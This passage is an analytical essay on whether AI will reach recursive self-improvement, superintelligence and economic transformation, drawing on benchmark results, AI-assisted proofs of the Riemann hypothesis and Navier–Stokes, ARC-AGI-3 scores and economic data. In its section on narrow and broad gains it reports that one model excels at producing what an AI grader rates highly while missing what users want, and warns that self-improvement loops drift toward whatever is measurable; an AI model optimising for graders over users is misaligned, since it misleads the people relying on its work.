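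Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least if collectives of AIs count, because AI's advantages in speed, memory and copying grow with computing power. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish when superintelligence would arrive. Ordinary scaling might reach it within a few years if it is two or three steps beyond the human level. If it is twenty steps beyond, spending will stop growing long before AI gets there, and a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement may be the only quick route.

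### Narrow and broad gains

If AI research becomes self-sustaining, the gains could be confined to the kinds of task that AI trains on, such as mathematics and programming, or they could extend to work like negotiating a contract, managing people or deciding which disease to study.

Current training methods favour narrow gains, because they work best on tasks where a computer can check a model's attempts. Progress on other tasks depends on how far those gains transfer. Suppose the length of the checkable tasks AI can handle doubles ten times, making it about 1,000 times as long as before. If each doubling brings a tenth of a doubling on other tasks, AI can handle other tasks only twice as long as before. If it brings nine-tenths of a doubling, AI can handle other tasks about 500 times as long.

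If skills transfer little between domains, an intelligence explosion could happen in a few domains without ever producing superintelligence. It might also stall, because AI research itself includes work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction.

The best reason to expect broad gains is that an AI with narrow skills can build one that learns a wide range of subjects, just as the inventor of a better teaching method does not have to master every subject taught with it. An AI that is good only at mathematics and code might devise a way to learn from a few examples or from vague feedback, and companies could then apply that method to law or management.

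In response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the related argument that the methods behind it should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He thinks this includes making AI better at making AI.

He is probably right that much of AI research is testable. But a company can only tell whether a new model is better at things it has tests for. It can measure within hours whether a change improves a coding score, but finding out whether the change improves a model's judgement about ten-year projects might take ten years. A self-improvement loop would therefore tend to improve whatever its owners can measure.

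OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, may be an example. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's impression, though mostly negative feedback from other users supports it.

To tell narrow gains from broad ones, researchers could test several generations of models on tasks that were not used in training and that people have to judge. If the gains are broad, scores on those tasks should rise along with scores on checkable ones. Researchers could also measure how much practice each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. If each generation needs less than the last, the self-improvement loop is making models better at learning, and they should catch up in their weak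 areas once companies work on those.

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this estimate concerns scores on well-specified tests, so it can't settle this question.

### What AI has proved in mathematics

Mathematics is where AI has advanced furthest, but the evidence for its main results differs in quality.

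| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard problems with known answers | OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids | OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026, and two mathematicians announced a stronger result in November |
| Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about prime numbers | Several independent programs have checked the formal proof |

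The Navier–Stokes problem is about whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. Genewein and colleagues describe OpenAI's result as a proof that the equations can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced their stronger solution on 20 November. Such proofs are only claims until outsiders check them.

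Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. He released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far too many for anyone to check by hand.

A formal proof can still mislead if the statement it proves differs subtly from the original hypothesis, or if the program that checks it has a bug. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, had confirmed that the statement matched the hypothesis and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions, and several programs written in different ways had accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

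IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities' certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a generalised version. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The prize rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. No human, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet.

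The result came as a surprise. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, only on 6 October. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls the earlier proof "a colossal shock" and the new one "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

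As thezvi notes, people had often named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so it is harder here than with earlier successes to argue that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. The proof also weakens the idea that AI can only recombine what it has read, since mathematicians expected a solution to require new mathematics or a connection nobody had seen.

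But Claude did not choose the problem or the starting point. Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks and steered it towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then went well beyond what he could do himself. The proof is strong evidence of narrow superhuman ability in a field where a computer can check every line, though the same AI might still struggle to plan a wedding, as Understanding AI points out.

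### Work that people have to judge

Results outside mathematics are much less impressive. Also on 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

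Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index. Evidently, a model can get the top score on an index that combines many benchmarks and still fail at an ordinary office job.

OpenAI's agents are much better at some parts of the company's research than others, according to OpenAI figures reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents now complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 72% when answering technical questions, but in only 29% when building environments for training and testing models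 and 25% when writing code for running models. OpenAI's specialists said that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came from people, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones.

These numbers do not fit neatly with the idea that AI is good at whatever a computer can check. Code for running models had the lowest success rate of the four, even though it is fairly easy to test whether such code produces the right output quickly. The agent may have to fit this code into large systems it does not know well, or researchers may give it harder problems of this kind. Easy checking helps AI learn a skill, but it does not remove the other difficulties of using that skill at work.

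AI is also getting better at some professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's internal test of consulting, finance and design projects. On a test that requires finding the right figures in spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. An employer could rely on the model for those questions, but would not know in advance which ones they were.

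### Why levels can differ while trends move together

Models' abilities are uneven, but a common factor seems to raise many of them at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) describes each model with one number, and that number has tracked METR's time horizon fairly closely. A single index could not summarise abilities well if they developed independently.

Statisticians can estimate how much of the variation in benchmark scores one dimension explains. If the sample mixes old and new models, a high share would be weak evidence that improving one ability improves another. Newer models have more computing power, more data and better training behind them, so most of their scores are higher. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged 4 to 14, largely because both increase with age. To test whether one ability brings another with it, researchers would have to improve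 one and measure the other.

In 2025 METR compared time horizons in different domains and found that they differed more than a hundredfold but grew at similar rates. The table uses invented starting values to show what this would mean for a strong domain and a weak one.

| Domain | Horizon at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, doubling every 4 months | 100 hours | 800 hours | 6,400 hours |
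| Weak, doubling every 4 months | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Weak, doubling every 8 months | 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |

If horizons in both domains double every four months, the strong domain's horizon stays 100 times as long, but the weak domain reaches any given level only about 27 months later. If the weak domain's horizon takes eight months to double, it needs about four and a half years to reach the strong domain's starting level, and the gap keeps growing.

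AI can be better in some domains than in others and still improve at similar rates across them, because ability and growth have different causes. Ability in a domain depends on how well the training data cover it, how easily a computer can score attempts, and how much the work relies on vision or unwritten context. Growth depends more on factors shared by all domains, such as chips and general improvements in training. If these shared factors dominate, AI will mostly just take longer to become capable in its weaker domains, which favours the single-path view.

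The trends may no longer move together. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam updates his comparison of benchmarks with real work and finds that the gap is growing. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from capability scores gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Between June and October, the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than such extrapolations predict.

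Naam's estimates require an 80% success rate, and the trend looks better if the required rate is lower. OpenAI's agents now complete 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In March, they completed only 23% of tasks that would take two to four hours. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

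Measured growth rates also depend on which tasks the testers include. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, even though many tasks stayed the same. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A modest difference in growth between two domains could therefore come from the choice of tasks.

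The shared trend is evidence that progress has been broad, but people and growing budgets drove most of that progress. In a closed loop, the AI system would select its own improvements and might concentrate on what it can measure, so the past correlations between abilities might not hold.

### What a test of superintelligence would need

Nobody can afford to test DeepMind's definition directly, by setting an AI against tens of thousands of experts for ten years in every domain. A workable substitute would need at least these features:

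- Outsiders draw the tasks at random from a long list of fields, after the developers have finished training the model.
- The tasks are real projects with unclear goals, limited budgets and other people to deal with.
- The competitors are the best organisations in each field, not average individuals.
- Success depends on what happens in the world, such as whether a drug works, and serious mistakes cost points.
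- Each field supplies enough projects to show whether the AI wins reliably or got lucky.

Waiting ten years for the human side would make the result useless. Testers could use projects that organisations have just completed but not yet published, as Kirgis and colleagues did on a small scale with two unpublished research papers. Testers could also compare the AI working alone with the same AI assisted by a large group of experts. Genewein and colleagues mention an alternative definition of superintelligence that AI would meet once the experts added almost nothing. They consider it harder to meet than their own.

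No current benchmark comes close to matching real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways in which METR acknowledges its tasks differ from it: a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that people at work may have to figure out what needs doing and may disagree about whether someone did it well.

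Benchmarks also have too low a ceiling. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. FrontierMath can't distinguish a model that solves all its problems from one that could do far more, and ARC-AGI-3 compares AI with ordinary people, not with organisations.

The Riemann proof comes closer to the right comparison than any of these benchmarks. A person and an AI achieved in weeks what the whole mathematical profession had not in 167 years. But it was one problem in one field, chosen by a human expert. Showing superintelligence would require the same advantage across fields, on problems that the AI's developers did not pick.

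It is far easier to show that a system is not superintelligent, because this only requires finding several important domains in which people reliably do better. Epoch AI's work and the evaluations that METR's staff rejected already suggest where to look.

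## Whether the other three need human-like AI

Many of the tasks that AI still does badly, such as working out what a colleague wants or designing a useful test, are ones that people learn on the job. AI may struggle with them because it lacks something human. If so, superintelligence and economic transformation might not happen until AI gains it. How plausible this is depends on whether AI lacks a human range of abilities, a human way of learning or human inner workings, and each possibility needs a different test.

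### Ten domains from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed test of range, requiring AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many kinds of tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and the AI test omits six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, leaving ten domains worth ten points each.

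| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Most of the tasks are easy for people. One is to say whether two made-up words rhyme, and another is to say whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can knows that its contents are mouldy. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but scores zero for storing long-term memories, which is tested by tasks such as recalling a shopping list from earlier in the day or the ending of a story from yesterday. Keeping a very long text in a model's working memory can mask this weakness, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this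 takes a lot of computing and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

The total score can mislead. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however high its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the same domain scores in a way that penalises imbalance, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem too, writing that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores instead of only the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate problem that the definition leaves open whether an AI qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

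The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, published in November, still used the original figures. GPT-6 Astra would surely score higher than 57% overall, but nobody seems to have scored it.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that depend on information from an earlier session. Without an added memory system, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 completed none of them. The design almost guarantees this result, since the models had no access to the earlier sessions, but the result does confirm that a more capable model cannot make up for missing memory. Adding memory creates other problems. In some of the tasks, a user renegotiates an amount over several sessions, as a scammer might, so a cautious model may refuse to act on what it remembers. This observation rests on only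 50 trials.

Of the other three properties, superintelligence requires nearly the whole range of human abilities by definition, while RSI and economic transformation do not. Even a superintelligence could be bad at, say, tapping a rhythm, because the definition covers only "virtually all" domains. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. They define AI that runs the whole of AI research, superintelligence, and AI that makes human labour obsolete as separate types, and note that some types can arrive before or after AGI. They give the iPhone as an example of economic value without generality.

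### Learning an unfamiliar game

A system with all human abilities might still have needed far more experience than a person to acquire them. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and ARC Prize, which he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the score for a level was the human number of actions divided by the AI's number, squared, with a maximum of 100%. If the human number was 10, an AI that took 20 actions scored (10/20)² = 25%, and one that took 100 scored 1%. Squaring the ratio further lowers the scores of systems that try everything until something works.

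Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the standard harness, and in September Astra reached 62.7%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet had said in advance that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Sceptics therefore can't easily dismiss the test by saying that enthusiasts picked it after the scores rose.

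Astra's headline scores on the two harnesses come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The gap between the harnesses remains when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra keeps its own notes, and the Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra did better at low effort with its earlier reasoning preserved than at maximum effort without it.

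The higher score seems the fairer one to compare with a human's, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. Live Science reports the objection that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter. Chollet was more permissive in July, when OpenAI used similar settings to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. He accepts general-purpose settings if they were not developed for the test and every customer can use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

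The gap leaves it unclear how much of Astra's success comes from learning better and how much from keeping better records. Outsiders cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. If the launch rule still applies, the lower score of 62.7% could mean that Astra took about 26% more actions than the human baseline on every level, or that it played most levels perfectly and failed the rest.

ARC Prize compared Astra's actions with those of the median player among people who completed each level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. It can therefore work out a small, unfamiliar game with fixed rules and definite goals with less trial and error than most people. But the count leaves out the model's practice during training and its reasoning between moves, so it doesn't show whether Astra acquired this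 ability as efficiently as a person does. Chollet's definition covers both the ability and the efficiency of acquiring it.

AI research does not seem to require much of this talent. The blogger Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, meaning that it carried out the later stages of that model's training. Yet Sol scored 7.8% on games that most people can work out. OpenAI made the claim at a product launch, and the later score of 38.3% narrows the contrast. Still, Sol contributed to AI development while learning new games much less efficiently than people do.

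### Passing for a person

Nobody has a comparable test for human-like inner workings. Conversation has often served as a substitute, following the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal of 1950 that a machine should try to pass as human in typed exchanges. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of this test in 2025. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and then had to decide which of the two was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*

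Guessing would have produced 50%. Participants found the model more convincing than the real person, so they must have relied on cues that poorly distinguish people from machines.

For decades many people regarded the Turing test as nearly impossible to pass and passing it as a strong sign of AGI, but passing it implies none of the other three properties. The machine only has to resemble an ordinary person for five minutes, and ordinary people do not design AI systems or outperform every expert. Superhuman ability would even be a handicap, since multiplying eight-digit numbers instantly would reveal the machine. Most jobs also require remembering what happened last week, which a short chat does not. The other three properties do not require passing the test either, because an AI that ran factories and laboratories could be bad at conversation. AGI Society includes Turing's test among many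 proposals and concludes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

Consciousness is a separate question, because the ten domains, ARC-AGI-3 and the Turing test all score what a system does rather than whether it experiences anything. Few people doubt that dogs feel pain, yet a dog would fail all three, and a program might pass them without feeling anything.

More demanding tests of behaviour would not close this gap. For example, researchers can check whether a model knows what it does not know by comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right. A good result would show accurate self-assessment, which a system could have without any experience. Whether a system has experience matters for how people ought to treat it, but RSI is a process, superintelligence is a level of performance and transformative AI is an effect. Their definitions do not include experience, so an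 unconscious system could meet all three.

### The argument from learning on the job

Learning the way humans do is therefore probably the kind of human likeness that matters most for the other three properties. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the best case that it is essential, by comparing how people and AI take up a new occupation. To make current AI better at a task, developers collect data, build training environments or change the algorithm, and then produce a new model. Dozens of experts spent many years getting AI to drive a car, whereas a person needs some hours of practice, with essentially the same brain that people had 100,000 years ago. People built the whole economy with that brain, without anyone having to redesign it for each trade.

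Byrnes expects real AGI to work the same way, with one design whose copies can learn any job. He says a cheap robot can already do laundry and make coffee when a person controls it remotely, so for such tasks the missing part is the software. He thinks AGI will probably need a different approach from language models and may arrive in the 2030s.

His argument is strongest when applied to the whole economy. If each of 5,000 occupations needed 30 experts for three years, automating them all would take 450,000 years of expert work, and many of the jobs would have changed by the end. Much of what a good employee knows is also specific to one workplace, such as which customer hates phone calls, and no central training project would collect it.

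The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks language models lack an intuitive grasp of how the physical world behaves. According to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he believes this may require more fundamental advances. Results on Meta's IntPhys 2 test supported him at the time. Models had to judge whether the events in a video were physically possible, and the best did only slightly better than chance.

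Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to bring large gains. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. If LeCun is right, AI would be held back most in robotics and manual work. Programming and mathematics depend much less on understanding how objects fall, so his argument is weaker against RSI.

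Christopher Kanan, another computer scientist, agrees that language models will not develop into human-like minds but draws a different conclusion. His essay *Retiring “AGI”* describes two paths. On one, systems like a starship's computer answer questions, operate software and transform work. On the other, researchers build synthetic minds that learn continually, simulate outcomes without putting them into words, and pursue their own goals. Kanan expects the first such minds by the mid-2030s.

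Kanan therefore thinks economic automation can come before human-like AI. He makes an exception for rare work such as inventing a new science or founding a research programme, because he thinks current systems mostly recombine what exists. AI's recent results on famous mathematical problems are some evidence against that view, but mathematicians had posed those problems long before, and founding a new field would be a harder test.

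### What fixed models already do

Current models normally have fixed weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so they don't retain what users teach them. Yet these models have produced most of the results that make people expect a single path. They complete nearly half of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research tasks, and METR thinks AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

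They also do commercial work. Live Science quotes an executive at Harvey, which develops AI for lawyers, as saying that Astra separates documents from established facts and finds unsupported assumptions. His praise comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, so it is weak evidence of quality, but it shows what work companies want such models to do.

Catalini, Hui and Wu predicted in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026) that AI would transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months without any machine that is "exactly like a human". That period has not yet ended. They think a system that holds most recorded knowledge can create great value by connecting ideas from distant fields. They also expect a "deeper acceleration" once models can learn continually, so they treat fixed weights as a real but temporary limit on AI.

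What AI does today, including partial recursive self-improvement and narrow superhuman ability, does not require human-like learning, but full automation still could. A fixed model does best on work that someone can describe completely at the start. A job that takes months depends on what the worker learned in earlier weeks, so a model's success at fully described work is poor evidence that it could do such a job.

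### Substitutes for human-like learning

Even full automation would require only that lessons accumulate somewhere, and that could be outside the model. An AI can write notes and search and reread its records. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as brittle workarounds, and Astra's results on the two harnesses show how much can depend on what a system carries forward. But organisations also rely on files and manuals, because employees forget things and leave.

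Developers can also retrain the model. Suppose a company collects the experience of all its deployed copies and releases an updated model every three months. As Drexler suggested with his example of self-driving cars, the fleet as a whole would learn as a person does, even though no single copy would. The fleet might learn about a rare medical complication faster than any doctor, since some copy would encounter it every day. But it would be slow to learn that a particular manager wants shorter reports, which a new human assistant could learn in a minute.

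Byrnes's comparison favours a single design that learns everything because retraining is expensive when people do the work. But if AI took over AI research, it could also prepare models for new occupations, and computing power would replace those 450,000 years of expert work. When a reader described learning a job as a form of RSI, Byrnes objected that nobody would say this of a person's first few months in a new post. He is right that the two are different, but RSI could replace learning on the job, so human-like learning might be a shortcut to full automation rather than a precondition for it.

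The same reasoning applies to a closed loop, in which each successor can learn from the records of its predecessor's research. The pace would depend on how often new models appear and how much of the relevant judgement is recorded. Superintelligence in the DeepMind sense, which means beating large organisations at ten-year projects, seems to require some way of accumulating experience, though not necessarily one that resembles human memory. Transformative AI depends least on being human-like. The Industrial Revolution left most human work to people, so AI could have an effect of that size without being able to learn every job.

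Continual learning may also arrive before anyone finds out how well the substitutes work. Khoja and Hiscott think it is the only gap in the ten domains that needs more than routine engineering. They think it needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, but probably not a change as large as the transformer. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Byrnes, who expects a wholly different approach, would presumably find those forecasts optimistic.

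Researchers could test the disagreement directly by giving an AI and a newly hired person the same unfamiliar job for six months and comparing how much each improved. The AI could use notes, search and scheduled retraining, but its developers could not build anything just for that job. Short benchmarks cannot replace such a trial, because new employees are often not much use on their first day either.

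## Whether capable AI transforms the economy

Even an AI that could learn any job would change the economy only after people put it to work. AI companies' sales have grown enormously, but US output and employment have not yet changed on anything like the scale of an industrial revolution. Supporters of the single-path view expect such a change within a few years of AI becoming capable enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take decades, however good the models become.

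### What a transformation would look like

The Industrial Revolution is an imprecise standard for economic transformation because its effect was large but slow. British output per person probably grew by less than 1% a year in the decades around 1800, so few people could have noticed the change from one year to the next. AI could have an effect of similar size, leaving the economy roughly three times as large as it would otherwise have been, either by raising growth from 2% to 4% a year for fifty years or by producing five years of the 30% annual growth in Davidson's model of explosive growth. A forecast of transformation should therefore specify both how large the change will be and how fast it will happen.

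| What would change | Official US series | Sign of a transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Real gross domestic product (GDP) | Years of growth far above the usual 2% to 3% |
| Productivity | Output per hour worked | A similar rise without longer hours |
| Labour's share of income | Labour share of business output | A fall well outside the range of past decades |
| Physical technology | No single series; industrial production, drug approvals and power generation come closest | Factories, medicines and power plants arriving several times as fast |

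The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The third-quarter rate is healthy but not unusual, since the economy grew at a rate of 4.4% in the same quarter a year earlier.

A single quarter's figure is also noisy. Four weeks earlier, the bureau's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* had put the same quarter's growth at 3.4%. The bureau also measures the economy by adding up incomes, which in theory should give the same answer as adding up output. For the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reported growth of 2.4% measured by incomes, compared with 4.4% measured by output. Discrepancies of this size could obscure an AI effect of one percentage point for years, but not one of 20 points.

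Some of the current growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Computers and related equipment for AI led business spending on equipment, according to The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (2026). Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, quoted in dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), credits a "rampant AI boom" and expects growth to rely increasingly on capital spending. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it. Rising output per hour in industries that use AI, such as law and insurance, would be better evidence of transformation.

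GDP can also understate a transformation. Statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it, so a product that becomes very cheap loses most of its weight. Doubling the output of an industry that accounts for 5% of spending adds 5 percentage points to growth, but if its prices then collapse and its share falls to 0.5%, another doubling adds only half a point. If AI made legal advice and tutoring almost free while rents and hospital bills stayed the same, many people's lives would change a great deal, but GDP would change much less.

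Labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is less sensitive to this problem. In US business it has fallen from roughly two-thirds after the Second World War to a little over half. Most of that decline came before language models, so another small drop would be weak evidence that AI had transformed the economy. A fall to 20% would be hard to explain unless machines had replaced workers on a huge scale.

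But a stable share would not prove that AI cannot replace workers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses the economist Alex Imas's suggestion that people may spend more and more on things whose value depends on the person who provides them. For example, audiences might still pay to hear a human pianist even if a machine played better. The essay argues that this is unlikely to protect most workers, since television and film have largely replaced live performers and tastes can change.

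### Four stages and the electric factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, explains why a powerful technology can take decades to change an economy. They divide the process into four stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matches each stage with the kind of evidence used to measure it.

| Stage | Example from software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
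| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Benchmarks |
| Products | Companies turn the models into coding agents | Studies of how much the product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which ways of working with agents are reliable | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Firms might have software made for each team instead of buying it | Economic statistics |

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He speculates that if agents could write ten million lines of code without serious faults, companies might make their own software instead of buying it from specialists. Even with better models, managers would still have to reorganise the industry themselves.

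His historical example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced only the engine with an electric power source, and they gained little. But wires could carry power wherever it was needed, so machines no longer had to sit near a belt and owners could arrange them in the order in which a product moved through the factory. Developing this arrangement took about 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labour laws.

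Narayanan thinks people who expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for workers are repeating the owners' mistake. Radiology is a good example so far. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet it has hired 55% more radiologists since then, according to Prospect. Reading scans was only part of the job, and people may order more scans when each one is quicker to read.

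Early adoption figures can also overstate how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey's estimated gain in labour productivity, 0.125% to 0.875%, assumes that AI makes those hours about 25% more productive. If people used AI for half of all working hours with the same gain per hour, productivity would rise by 12.5%. That would be a large gain for the economy, but it would happen only once unless the tools kept improving.

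Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself, according to the slides. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies had to put cars on the road to find out what went wrong, fix it and expand to more roads. If other occupations work the same way, capability cannot get far ahead of use, and the four stages form a loop instead of a sequence.

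The 40 years apply to a whole economy, but a single factory could change much faster. In Noahpinion, Smith argues that firms usually adopt a technology when it crosses a threshold of usefulness, after which productivity rises quickly for a while and then levels off. He cites work by Fiszbein and colleagues that found this pattern in electrification. He therefore doubts models in which smoothly improving AI produces smoothly rising GDP.

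Suppose an agent saves a firm $100 on each job, but each mistake costs $2,000 to fix. If the agent makes mistakes on 6% of jobs, the firm loses an average of $20 a job. At 4%, it gains $20. A modest improvement can thus turn a useless product into one that every firm in the industry wants. A national change that takes forty years may consist of many such jumps at different times, so its overall speed depends on how many industries cross their thresholds together. A general-purpose model could push several industries past their thresholds at once, which electric motors did not do.

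### Why AI might not need 40 years

Critics of the electricity comparison accept the history but doubt that it applies to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than the technology. It compares AI instead with smartphones, search and social media, which spread within years. But phones and social media spread quickly as products for individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor already expect early adoption to be faster than the reorganisation of work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

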